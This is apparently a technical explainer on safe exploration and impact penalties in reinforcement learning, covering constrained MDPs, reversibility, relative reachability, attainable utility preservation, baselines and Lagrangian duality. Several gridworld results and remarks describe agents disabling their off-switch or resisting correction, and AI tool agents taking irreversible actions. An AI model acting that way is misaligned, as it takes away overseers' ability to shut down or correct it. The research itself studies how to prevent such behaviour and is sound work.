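The exact correction would multiply each difference P − P̄ by the chance of return from s′ in the same MDP and average the results. That chance is hard to compute, but it lies between 0 and 1, so the product is at least min(0, P − P̄). Replacing the product with this minimum gives a lower bound on the true safety level and makes the correction negative or zero. The conference printing of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper has min in the algorithm but max in the theorem. The max must be a misprint. Because the differences average to zero, max would give a correction of the same size but with a plus sign, and uncertainty would make a policy look safer.

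Step one now includes σ for every uncertain move on the way home. Step two includes it for every uncertain move on the way out, and in the notation used here the constraint is

Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) [ v*(s) + γ/(1−γ) · σ(s,a) ] ≥ δ

It is still linear in d, because σ depends only on the belief. For the glue, σ is −0.5 per attempt, and a repair in the averaged MDP takes two attempts on average. These corrections total −1, which cancels the apparent success probability of 1, so v* is 0 and p can be at most 0.1, compared with the exact limit of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel report that the correction was twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds, and halving it for the glue gives the exact v* of 0.5.

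In an earlier workshop paper of the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel write out the linear program in terms of expected visit counts, which are occupancies without the factor 1−γ. They also show that two other limits have the same structure: a minimum expected reward while the robot explores, and a maximum probability of leaving a set of states that an expert has declared safe.

### Exploring Mars

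Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km piece of Martian terrain, divided into a 50×100 grid. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and be unable to get out. It had a rough height map from orbit and could measure nearby heights more accurately. They scored each setting by how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of the rover's remaining uncertainty.

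| Safety level δ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Exploration methods of this kind assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. When it isn't, a rover that ignores the way back can lose access to most of the map. Among the constrained rovers, a looser limit allowed more exploration. A constraint based on the averaged MDP without the correction did as badly as no constraint, even at δ = 0.98. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all, because its height estimates were never certain. These results all come from a single stretch of terrain.

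The rover replanned after every step, each time treating its current position as home. The guarantee therefore covers each plan separately, and small risks can accumulate over 15,000 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) addresses this by giving each step its own risk allowance. If a backup policy can recover from the state at each step within that step's allowance, the total risk over the run is at most the sum of the allowances.

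Moldovan and Abbeel also removed the randomness that solutions to constrained MDPs usually have, because it sometimes sent the rover on aimless walks. Whenever the solution gave several actions a positive probability, the rover took the safest one. In the vase room, an agent following this rule always takes the long way, which lowers its return by 0.009 and saves the vase.

### Sushi, boxes and other people's files

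Reversibility is too strict as a general limit on side effects. It rules out the omelette from the first section and, like the zero constraint in the room with the cat, can force the robot to prevent changes that it did not cause. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner, and the robot can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. If home is the set of states with the sushi uneaten, the meal is an irreversible loss. Suppose the diner would eat at step 5. The steps from then on have a total weight of 0.59, so a robot with δ = 0.91 has to prevent the meal in about 85% of runs.

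It is also insensitive to the size of a change. In another of their environments, the agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or to the side, where the agent can push it back. But pushing it back leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box, so the exact starting state is unreachable in both cases and both get the full penalty, as in the vase room with the start state as home. For the same reason, a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues respond with relative reachability, which counts how many states have become harder to reach.

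The opposite error is to treat a change as harmless because someone could undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) examines this for AI agents that use software tools. Its example is a public message that people may have read before it was deleted. By its definition, an agent can restore something exactly only if it has a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. If the model of the environment leaves out what the readers know, v* will be 1 for a message that has done lasting harm.

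Returning to an earlier state can cause side effects. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, another writer changed a file after the agent had edited it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original contents but erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes preserved this work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for someone to check when they overlapped. Similarly, when the agent deleted a database table it had created, the database looked exactly as it had at the start, but a row that someone else had since added to the table was lost. Under the constraint, restoring the file and deleting the table both count as complete successes, because v* records only whether the agent gets back.

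It can also be unclear whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from harmless to irreversible. When one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original class, while 67 were more pessimistic and six were less pessimistic. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The planner would need the same assumptions to compute v*.

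### Safe routes home

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) simplified the problem. Turchetta and colleagues object that Moldovan and Abbeel's method solves a large linear program at every step, which is slow even for small state spaces. Their own algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes the robot knows where each move leads but not which states are safe. The robot estimates safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places from nearby measurements and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

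SafeMDP lets the robot visit a state only if the state is almost certainly safe and the robot can both reach it and get back from it through safe states. Requiring a safe way back fills a gap in v*, which would allow a route home that ran over a second vase. Because moves are deterministic and the algorithm tolerates no loss of return, the constraint on occupancy reduces to a list of permitted states, with d(s) = 0 for all others. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP explores everything the robot can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe state.

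"Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes" tests the SafeMDP algorithm with a simulated rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars that includes a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. With SafeMDP, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the requirement that it be able to return, the rover soon got stuck. When the algorithm kept only that requirement and treated all terrain as drivable, the rover attempted an unsafe slope at the edge of the crater.

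*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP to moves with random results. The method keeps only states from which the robot can return with probability 1 without leaving the safe states. To find them, it looks for states where some action has a positive chance of leading towards home and no chance of leaving the candidate set, then repeats the search on the surviving states until nothing changes. A positive chance is enough because the robot can keep trying. The method would let the robot break a vase if it could try to repair it without limit, but not if it had only one attempt, with a 50% chance of success. For continuous state spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement to return because tracking the sets becomes too difficult. The robot still avoids states it believes to be unsafe, but it may get stuck before finishing its task.

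All of these methods assume that the robot can compute a good return policy. When it has to learn one, its actual chance of getting back may be much lower than v*. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated robot keeps a learned recovery policy as a permanent fallback. The paper reports 2 to 21 times fewer falls during training on three robots, even counting the falls while learning the recovery policy. On a fourth robot, a poor recovery policy led to about three times as many falls as having none.

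Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) studied irreversible mistakes in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. In one task, a simulated robot arm has to move an object to a target on a table, and nobody resets the scene after a mistake. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf below the edge, within the arm's reach, objects left the table as often as before, but none ended up out of reach. In a separate navigation task, learning methods that include a recovery policy or a safety constraint also got trapped more often as the trap grew.

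If the risk of getting trapped stays above some fixed positive level at every step, the agent eventually gets trapped. A safety level δ below 1 does not rule this out, because discounting gives late steps little weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot that runs a 1% risk of getting trapped at every step still satisfies δ = 0.91.

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot satisfy any such constraint reliably. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Moldovan and Abbeel's belief and Turchetta and colleagues' smooth safety measure supply the missing knowledge by letting the robot judge a move before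 making it. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states and apply the answers to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero over time. The result covers environments with infinitely many states and irreversible moves, but convergence can be very slow. For a state space with n dimensions, their bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), which for ten dimensions is nearly proportional to T.

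## Which impact penalties are linear in occupancy

Because reversibility is insensitive to the size of a change, researchers have proposed finer measures of impact, mostly as penalties to subtract from the reward. Krakovna and colleagues give these penalties a common form, in which the agent receives at each step

r(s_t, a_t) − β · D(s_{t+1}; b_{t+1})

Here b is the baseline state, D measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the multiplier. The designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately.

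To turn such a penalty into a budget, the designer drops β and sets an upper limit on the expected discounted total of D. As the first section showed, this limit is linear in the occupancy measure if the costs c(s,a) don't depend on the policy. All the usual deviation measures meet this condition, but some baselines make the costs depend on the policy.

### Measuring the deviation

Let R(x;y) be the reachability of state y from state x under the best policy for getting there, with a journey of n steps again counting as γ_r^n. If γ_r = 1, this is the probability of ever arriving. The unreachability of the baseline is

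D(s;b) = 1 − R(s;b)

With the starting state as the baseline, this is essentially the cost from the previous section. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all states x:

D(s;b) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max( R(b;x) − R(s;x), 0 )

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. They assume that the designer has probably specified the reward badly and will correct it later, so the agent should stay able to pursue other reward functions. They give it a set of n auxiliary goals and penalise changes in the auxiliary values V_i. As a deviation measure, attainable utility is

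D(s;b) = (1/n) Σ_i | V_i(b) − V_i(s) |

Relative reachability is roughly the special case of Turner and colleagues' penalty with one goal per state, except that it ignores gains. They count gains too because they want to penalize an agent for avoiding being switched off, which keeps its auxiliary values high.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the agent an auxiliary reward for being well placed to do future tasks. After its present task, the agent may receive another task i with probability F(i), and the reward is proportional to Σ_i F(i) V_i(s). When a baseline b is added, the agent gets credit for a task only once both it and an imaginary agent starting from b would have finished it. If moves are deterministic, the credit is min(V_i(s), V_i(b)). This falls short of V_i(b) by max(V_i(b) − V_i(s), 0), so the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. As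 a constraint, the method sets a minimum on the credit.

All four measures use only optimal values, which depend on the transition probabilities and the auxiliary goals. The planner can compute these values before it plans for the robot's own task.

These penalties can still measure the wrong thing. In the vase room, the robot can reach all four states from the start, but from either goal state it can reach only that state. With undiscounted relative reachability and the start as baseline, both goal states have a deviation of 3/4, so the measure counts reaching the goal as damage. If the robot can instead move freely after reaching the goal, there are six states, one for each combination of three positions and two vase conditions. Breaking the vase then makes three of them unreachable, which gives a deviation of 0.5, while taking the long way gives a deviation of 0.

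### Starting states and inaction

If the baseline is a fixed starting state s_0, the deviation D(s;s_0) depends only on s, so it can serve directly as c(s). (Krakovna and colleagues count each deviation one step earlier, which only multiplies the total by 1/γ.) If runs can begin in different states, the state must include the run's starting state.

With "vase intact" as the only auxiliary goal in the vase room, the auxiliary reward is 1 at every step the vase is whole. The auxiliary value, multiplied by 1−γ, is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. It therefore differs from its starting value by 1 in the goal state with the broken vase and by 0 in every other state, so the expected cost is the occupancy of that goal state, 0.9p.

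A starting-state baseline penalizes the agent for every change, including the diner eating the meal in the sushi example. An alternative is to compare the state at step t with the state that would have resulted by then if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The cost of a state then depends on when the agent is in it. If the diner would eat at step 5, an uneaten dish matches the baseline at step 3 but not at step 8. The ordinary occupancy measure adds visits at these two steps together, so a cost vector on ordinary states can't assign them different costs.

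The penalty becomes linear in occupancy if the state includes the baseline state b alongside the actual state s, because each pair then has a fixed penalty D(s;b). The agent cannot influence b, which evolves as if the agent were inactive. The flow constraints take the same form as before, but there can be |S|² pairs instead of |S| states. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, b takes only one value at each step, so the state can include the time step instead of b.

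Chance events make this harder. Suppose a person walks in and breaks the vase in 10% of runs. If the planner simulates the baseline independently, then in 9% of runs the person breaks the real vase but not the simulated one, and a measure of losses penalizes a robot that did nothing. So s and b have to share the same randomness, so that the person breaks both vases or neither. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* suggests comparing runs with the same random seed, but leaves open how to do so outside a simulator.

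There is one case in which the ordinary state is enough. If the deviation is a plain difference V(b) − V(s), without an absolute value or a cut-off at zero, the expected total splits in two:

Σ_s d_0(s) V(s) − Σ_s d(s) V(s) ≤ ε

Here d_0 is the occupancy measure of doing nothing. The first sum is the same for every policy, so the planner can compute it once and move it to the other side. But gains offset losses, so a robot that shut the cat out could again break the vase itself.

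### Stepwise inaction

Turner and colleagues avoid the dependence on time by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Their baseline, stepwise inaction, branches off from the agent's current state. The cost in attainable utility preservation is

c(s,a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op) |

where Q_i(s,a) is the best return for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and "no-op" is the action of doing nothing. This passes the test on the ordinary state. Each Q_i assumes that the agent will pursue goal i optimally after the present step, so the policy for the actual task does not appear in it. The published penalty also divides c(s,a) by Σ_i Q_i(s,no-op) to put it on a common scale. That number depends only on s, so the result is still a fixed cost vector.

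In the vase room, with "vase intact" as the only auxiliary goal, the normalised values in the start state are:

- Q(start, wait) = 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1
- Q(start, long) = 1
- Q(start, short) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, because the vase is whole only at step 0

The penalty is 0.9 for the short way and 0 for the long way. Nothing the robot does later affects the vase, so all other penalties are 0 too. Since d(start, short) = 0.1p, the expected penalty is 0.09p, compared with 0.9p for the occupancy of the broken vase. Attainable utility preservation penalizes the act of breaking the vase, whereas the occupancy of the broken state measures how long the vase stays broken. The two are proportional as long as nobody can repair the vase, so a budget of 0.009 on the act is equivalent to the earlier budget of 0.09 on the duration.

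The penalty and the duration cost no longer agree if the robot can repair the vase in one step. The best policy for "vase intact" would then repair it at once, so Q(start, short) rises to 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91 and the penalty for the short way is only 0.09. A robot that always takes the short way has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, which is exactly within the old budget, even if it never repairs the vase. Repairing adds a further penalty of 0.09, the absolute difference between the auxiliary values of repairing (0.9) and waiting a step (0.81) in the broken state. Repairing at step 1 in every run therefore raises the expected penalty from 0.009 to 0.0171. The duration cost instead falls when the robot repairs the vase, as the previous section showed. Counting only losses would remove the penalty for repairing but would still not reward it.

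Stepwise inaction has a practical advantage for a constraint. Doing nothing always has a penalty of 0, so the linear program has a solution for any budget of zero or more, unless the designer adds other requirements. The zero constraint in the room with the cat had no solution.

### Delayed effects

Comparing single steps can undercount effects that take time. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on. The penalty for disabling the switch should be 1/(1−γ), the full difference between staying on and being off. The formula gives only 1, because it is calculated as if an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would have acted to stay on anyway. After normalisation with γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.1 instead of 1.

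The remedy is an inaction rollout. The planner simulates the agent taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a fixed later step, which means adding the time to the state. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole rollout. For an auxiliary value V in a deterministic environment, the average satisfies

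RV(s) = (1−γ) V(s) + γ RV(I(s))

where I(s) is the state that follows s if the agent does nothing. (The paper prints an extra factor of 1−γ in the last term, which does not follow from its own definition.) Both versions are compatible with a linear constraint, because the planner knows in advance what happens if the agent does nothing.

Rollouts create a different problem, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* illustrates with a trip to a shop. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes it does nothing afterwards and so leaves the door open. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving without closing the door adds no further penalty. The total penalty is the same whether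 or not the agent closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

The constraint is linear because the planner fixes the penalty for opening the door in advance, regardless of whether the agent later closes it. This also causes the failure.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction. In its example, an agent that jumps should get credit for its plan to land. An agent that planned to close the door would then receive no penalty for the vase. But the penalty would then depend on the policy that the linear program is supposed to find.

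The vase room shows what goes wrong. Let the cost of an action be the probability that the vase ends up broken if the robot follows its own policy afterwards. Write w, x and y for the occupancies of waiting, the short way and the long way in the start state. The short way costs 1 and the long way 0. A robot that waits will eventually break the vase with probability x/(x+y), so the expected cost is

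x + w · x/(x+y)

This is not linear in d, and the policies within a budget may not form a convex set. Suppose the budget is 0.1. A robot that takes the short way at once has x = 0.1 and a cost of 0.1. Another robot waits with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise takes the long way, at a cost of 0. Both are within the budget. The policy whose occupancies are the average of theirs has w = 0.237, x = 0.05 and y = 0.026, and its cost is 0.205, which is over the budget. Its cost is higher because it spends a lot of time waiting while likely to break the vase later, and that prospect is penalized at every step.

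Dependence on the past is easier to handle. The post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced attainable utility preservation, penalizes each action separately so that later actions cannot cancel earlier penalties. If an agent replans after every step and past penalties no longer count, it may keep pressing a penalized button for as long as it expects to be lucky next time. To prevent this, the post adds the past penalties to every plan that involves acting. In a linear program, this requires including the total penalty so far in the state. A plan made once for the whole run does not need this larger state, since its budget covers every step.

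### Interference and offsetting under a budget

Interference means departing from the default course of events for a reason other than the task, such as taking sushi away from a diner. Under the definition in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than doing nothing does.

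The paper's simplest example has two states. By default, the environment moves from x_0 to x_1 and cannot return, but the agent can keep it in x_0. A future task requires x_0 with probability F(0) or x_1 with probability F(1). The agent can still reach both states from x_0, so without a baseline it gains by preventing the change whenever F(0) > (1−γ) F(1). At γ = 0.9, it interferes unless a task requiring x_1 is at least ten times as likely as one requiring x_0. The paper proves that if the baseline is inaction from the start, no policy does better than doing nothing in a deterministic environment.

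Replacing the penalty with a budget doesn't remove such incentives, because both measure a policy's impact by ⟨d,c⟩. If interfering lowers ⟨d,c⟩ without reducing return, the interfering policy scores higher under a penalty, and it also meets any budget that the original policy meets. If the original policy is over budget, the constraint may require interference, as it did with the diner's meal in the previous section. Under either inaction baseline, taking the sushi away counts as impact, while leaving it alone doesn't.

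Offsetting means undoing one's own effects to get closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues test for it with a vase that will fall off a conveyor belt and break unless the robot removes it. The robot is rewarded for taking the vase off the belt. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase breaks in the baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The robot can undo this deviation by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

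A budget has the same effect. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 by default, and the robot can rescue it, collect the reward and put it back so that it breaks at step 6. Let γ = 0.9 and let the penalty be 1 at every step where the vase is whole but would have been broken. Keeping the vase incurs a penalty of 0.59, and putting it back incurs 0.059. With a budget of 0.09, a robot that maximises reward rescues the vase in every run but has to let it break in at least 94% of them.

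Stepwise inaction removes this incentive because the robot is penalized only for taking the vase off. But it also removes the incentive for desirable offsetting, such as closing the front door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommends inaction from the start, together with a reward for every state in which the task is complete. The robot would then receive a reward at each step when the rescued vase is whole.

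Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to using a reward to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent it may also outweigh real side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Some tasks have no clear point of completion. And an agent that keeps earning a reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and suggest using a causal model to identify which changes are consequences of the task, so that the agent preserves those and can undo the rest.

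### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure on agents that learned by trial and error in small gridworlds. For each penalty they tried eight multipliers and kept the one that did best on the designer's true objective, which the agent could not see. The table lists which deviation measures led to the desired behaviour under these best-case settings.

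| Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi alone | Unreachability only | All | All |
| Keep the rescued vase off the belt | All | Undiscounted unreachability; undiscounted relative reachability if it counts only losses | All |
| Push the box aside, not into the corner | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Relative reachability, attainable utility | Relative reachability, attainable utility |

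Unreachability passes the sushi test for the wrong reason. Krakovna explains in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the agent cannot return to the exact starting state whatever it does, even if it saves the dish, so the penalty is constant and does not affect its behavior. In the vase test, undiscounted measures of loss avoid offsetting because they assign no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to remove by putting the vase back.

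Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions. The penalized agents planned with a perfect model, except for the version without rollouts.

| Agent | Tests failed |
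|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction with rollouts | None |
| The same without rollouts | Off-switch |
| The same, counting only losses | Off-switch |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Vase on belt |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Off-switch, vase on belt |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

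Five random goals were enough for the version without rollouts to prevent the side effects it could avoid at all. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually goes along with the ability to pursue others. They also expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used stepwise inaction and counted gains. That would mean these choices matter more than the choice between states and goals.

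The two groups agree that a penalty that counts only losses leads an agent to disable its off-switch, but they disagree about the starting-state baseline. With that baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty they tested, whereas Turner and colleagues found that their agent disabled it. The implementations differed, so the results do not isolate the effect of the baseline.

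*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* tested its method on the sushi, vase and box gridworlds and on two puzzles in which the agent collects coins among movable boxes. The reversibility reward prevented the side effect in the vase gridworld but not in the others, where the task requires irreversible moves. The future-task reward, when computed exactly, prevented the side effects in every environment except the larger puzzle, where exact computation was infeasible. The agent took the sushi in every episode without a baseline and never took it with one. When a small neural network estimated the values, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode. The agent still caused 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase gridworld and 1.04 in the larger puzzle, compared with 3 for an agent without a penalty.

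These agents all subtracted a penalty rather than working within a budget. A budget would create incentives in the same directions, but the success rates may differ.

### What counts as doing nothing

A gridworld has an action that leaves everything as it is. In the interview, Krakovna says the real world has no clear equivalent, which could be an obstacle to using these measures. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If impact is measured against that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

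The cost formula can reverse the intended preference. Suppose the vase robot is already rolling towards the vase and will break it unless it steers away. Doing nothing now has the same auxiliary value as taking the short way, 0.1, so breaking the vase has a cost of 0. The long way has an auxiliary value of 1 and a cost of 0.9. With a budget of zero, the robot must break the vase. If the formula counts only losses, both routes have a cost of 0, so the robot chooses the faster one.

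A designer can replace the no-op with any other default policy, such as following the road, and the constraint stays linear as long as the designer fixes that policy beforehand. Lindner and colleagues note that designing a safe default for tasks with continuous control takes expert knowledge and isn't always feasible.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) represent inaction with a separate set of transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent, rather than as something the agent does. If a person would otherwise be driving, these probabilities describe that person's driving. Marklund and colleagues use the value computed from them to judge whether an agent has done harm, not to constrain it, but the same probabilities could supply a baseline for stepwise inaction. Because they don't depend on the policy, the penalty would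 still be linear in occupancy. However, the designer would need a model of what people do in the agent's absence.

The deviation measure also needs information about what people want. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the total mass of its waste, so it might choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces more oxygen. The mass of waste is a linear cost, so the constraint would enforce its limit exactly, but the limit would be on the wrong quantity. Krakovna says in the interview that an impact measure probably can't be useful without taking account of human values. People could supply this information by choosing the auxiliary goals or their weights.

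### An objective that arrives later

Most of these penalties began as intuitions about impact. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, instead ask what an agent should do if it will learn its true objective only later. A human knows the true reward function R, while the agent has only a probability distribution over the possibilities. At each step there is a probability q that the human reveals R, after which the agent pursues it optimally. Until then, the agent does best by maximising

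R′(s) = (1−q) E[ R(s) ] + q E[ V_R(s) ]

with the discount factor (1−q)γ. V_R(s) is the best discounted total of R from state s, without the normalising factor 1−γ. The first term is the reward that the agent expects from its present state, and the second is how well it could do from there if it learned the objective.

R′ depends only on the state, so the agent's objective is linear in its occupancy measure. This measure covers only the time before the human reveals R, so its discount factor is smaller. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the discount factor is 0.81, and the effective horizon shrinks from 10 steps to about 5. A designer who wanted a budget instead could set a minimum for the expected V_R, which is linear in the same occupancy measure.

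In the vase room, suppose the person will turn out to want the vase intact with probability h. If they do, only the intact goal gives a reward; otherwise both goals do. The short way has an expected return of 0.9(1−h) and the long way a return of 0.81, so the robot should take the long way and spare the vase if h is above 0.1. The value of q makes no difference, because the first move commits the robot to a route before the answer can arrive. Waiting for the answer delays the reward, and the return is never higher than that of the long way.

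Turner and colleagues also rewrite R′ to resemble the earlier penalties, as the expected reward minus q/(1−q) times the amount by which E[V_R] in the present state falls short of its value under a baseline policy. But this is the plain difference from before, and the baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out when policies are compared. The derivation therefore justifies penalising a loss of auxiliary value but gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline remains "more of an art than a science", and they do not derive any existing penalty as a solution.

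Without an effective baseline, the agent again has an incentive to interfere. If it may later receive an objective involving sushi, it has a reason to keep the sushi from the diner, unless its distribution over objectives gives enough weight to the diner's meal. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to preserve its own options may prevent people from correcting it.

Turner and colleagues tested whether attainable utility preservation does well by this standard in the crate and person gridworlds, revealing the true objective at step 10. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the penalised agent scored far higher than an agent without a penalty. When the true objective was the exact opposite, the penalised agent scored only slightly lower. Removing the absolute value from the penalty did not change the agent's behaviour in either gridworld. On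 1,000 random objectives, the penalised agent did better on 78% in the crate gridworld but only 49% in the person gridworld, where the median difference was close to zero. They could not explain why the two gridworlds differed.

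## A fixed penalty compared with a budget

Krakovna and colleagues could choose their multipliers by checking an objective hidden from the agent. Outside an experiment, a designer has no such objective to check and must choose a multiplier or a budget in advance.

Suppose the designer has fixed the impact cost c. With a penalty, the planner maximises ⟨d,r⟩ − λ⟨d,c⟩, where λ is the multiplier (β in the previous section). With a budget, it maximises ⟨d,r⟩ subject to ⟨d,c⟩ ≤ ε. The flow constraints apply in both cases. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so any MDP method can solve it.

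### The price of a unit of harm

To turn the budget into a penalty, charge the agent λ for each unit of expected cost above ε and pay it λ for each unit below. The agent then maximises the Lagrangian:

L(d,λ) = ⟨d,r⟩ − λ(⟨d,c⟩ − ε), with λ ≥ 0

For a fixed λ, the term λε is the same for every policy, so the Lagrangian is the penalised objective plus a constant. Let g(λ) be the maximum of the Lagrangian over all occupancy measures, and let P(ε) be the best return within the budget. A policy within the budget has an impact of at most ε, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. Therefore g(λ) ≥ P(ε) for every λ ≥ 0. The duality gap is the lowest value of g minus P(ε).

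The gap is zero because P is concave. Let d₁ and d₂ be the best occupancy measures for the budgets ε₁ and ε₂. Their average is also an occupancy measure. Its cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its return is the average of the two returns, so P at the average budget is at least that high. A concave graph has a straight line that touches it at ε and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of this line λ*:

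P(e) ≤ P(ε) + λ*(e − ε), for every budget e

A policy with cost e has a return of at most P(e), so by this inequality its Lagrangian at λ* is at most P(ε). This holds for every policy, so g(λ*) ≤ P(ε). Since g is never below P(ε), g(λ*) = P(ε).

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for continuous states and actions as well. The result is less obvious in terms of policies, because the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof assumes Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the budget. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) notes that for linear limits, it is enough for some policy to meet the budget. The equivalence therefore extends to budgets of zero, which no policy can go below.

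A small increase in ε raises the best return by the slope λ* times that increase. In the vase room, with c equal to 1 in the broken goal, P(ε) = 0.81 + 0.1ε up to a budget of 0.9, so raising the budget from 0.09 to 0.10 raises the best return by 0.001. Beyond 0.9, the robot already breaks the vase in every run, so a larger budget doesn't raise the return and λ* is 0.

Even with the wrong multiplier, g(λ) is an upper limit on the best value achievable within the budget. At λ = 0.2 and ε = 0.09, g is 0.81 + 0.018 = 0.828, compared with a true optimum of 0.819. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), which studies how to choose measurements when each one costs money, points out that the error in this limit is exactly g(λ) − g(λ*).

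All this assumes the planner knows the transition probabilities. A cautious designer may want the limit to hold under the worst of several possible transition models. The worst model can differ from policy to policy, and *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) explains that the occupancy measures then no longer form a convex set, so the proof fails. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap and finds that the gap vanishes when the possible models coincide.

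### Why no multiplier selects the budget's policy

A zero gap means that the best multiplier gives the right value. It does not mean that the penalised agent follows the right policy. If the vase robot takes the short way with probability p and otherwise the long way, its penalised return is

0.81 + 0.09p − 0.9λp = 0.81 + 0.9p(0.1 − λ)

At λ = 0.099 the robot breaks the vase in every run, and at λ = 0.101 it never does. At exactly 0.1, every value of p gives the same penalized return, 0.81. A budget of 0.09 selects p = 0.1, but no fixed λ makes that policy the only optimal one. No other reward function on the same states can do so either, because every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

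*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect to break even with any strategy. She should still play each move a third of the time, since Bob could exploit anything else. Similarly, all values of p are equally good at a penalty of λ = 0.1, but only p = 0.1 leaves no reason to change the penalty. If p is higher, the robot is over budget and the penalty should rise, and if p is lower, the penalty should fall.

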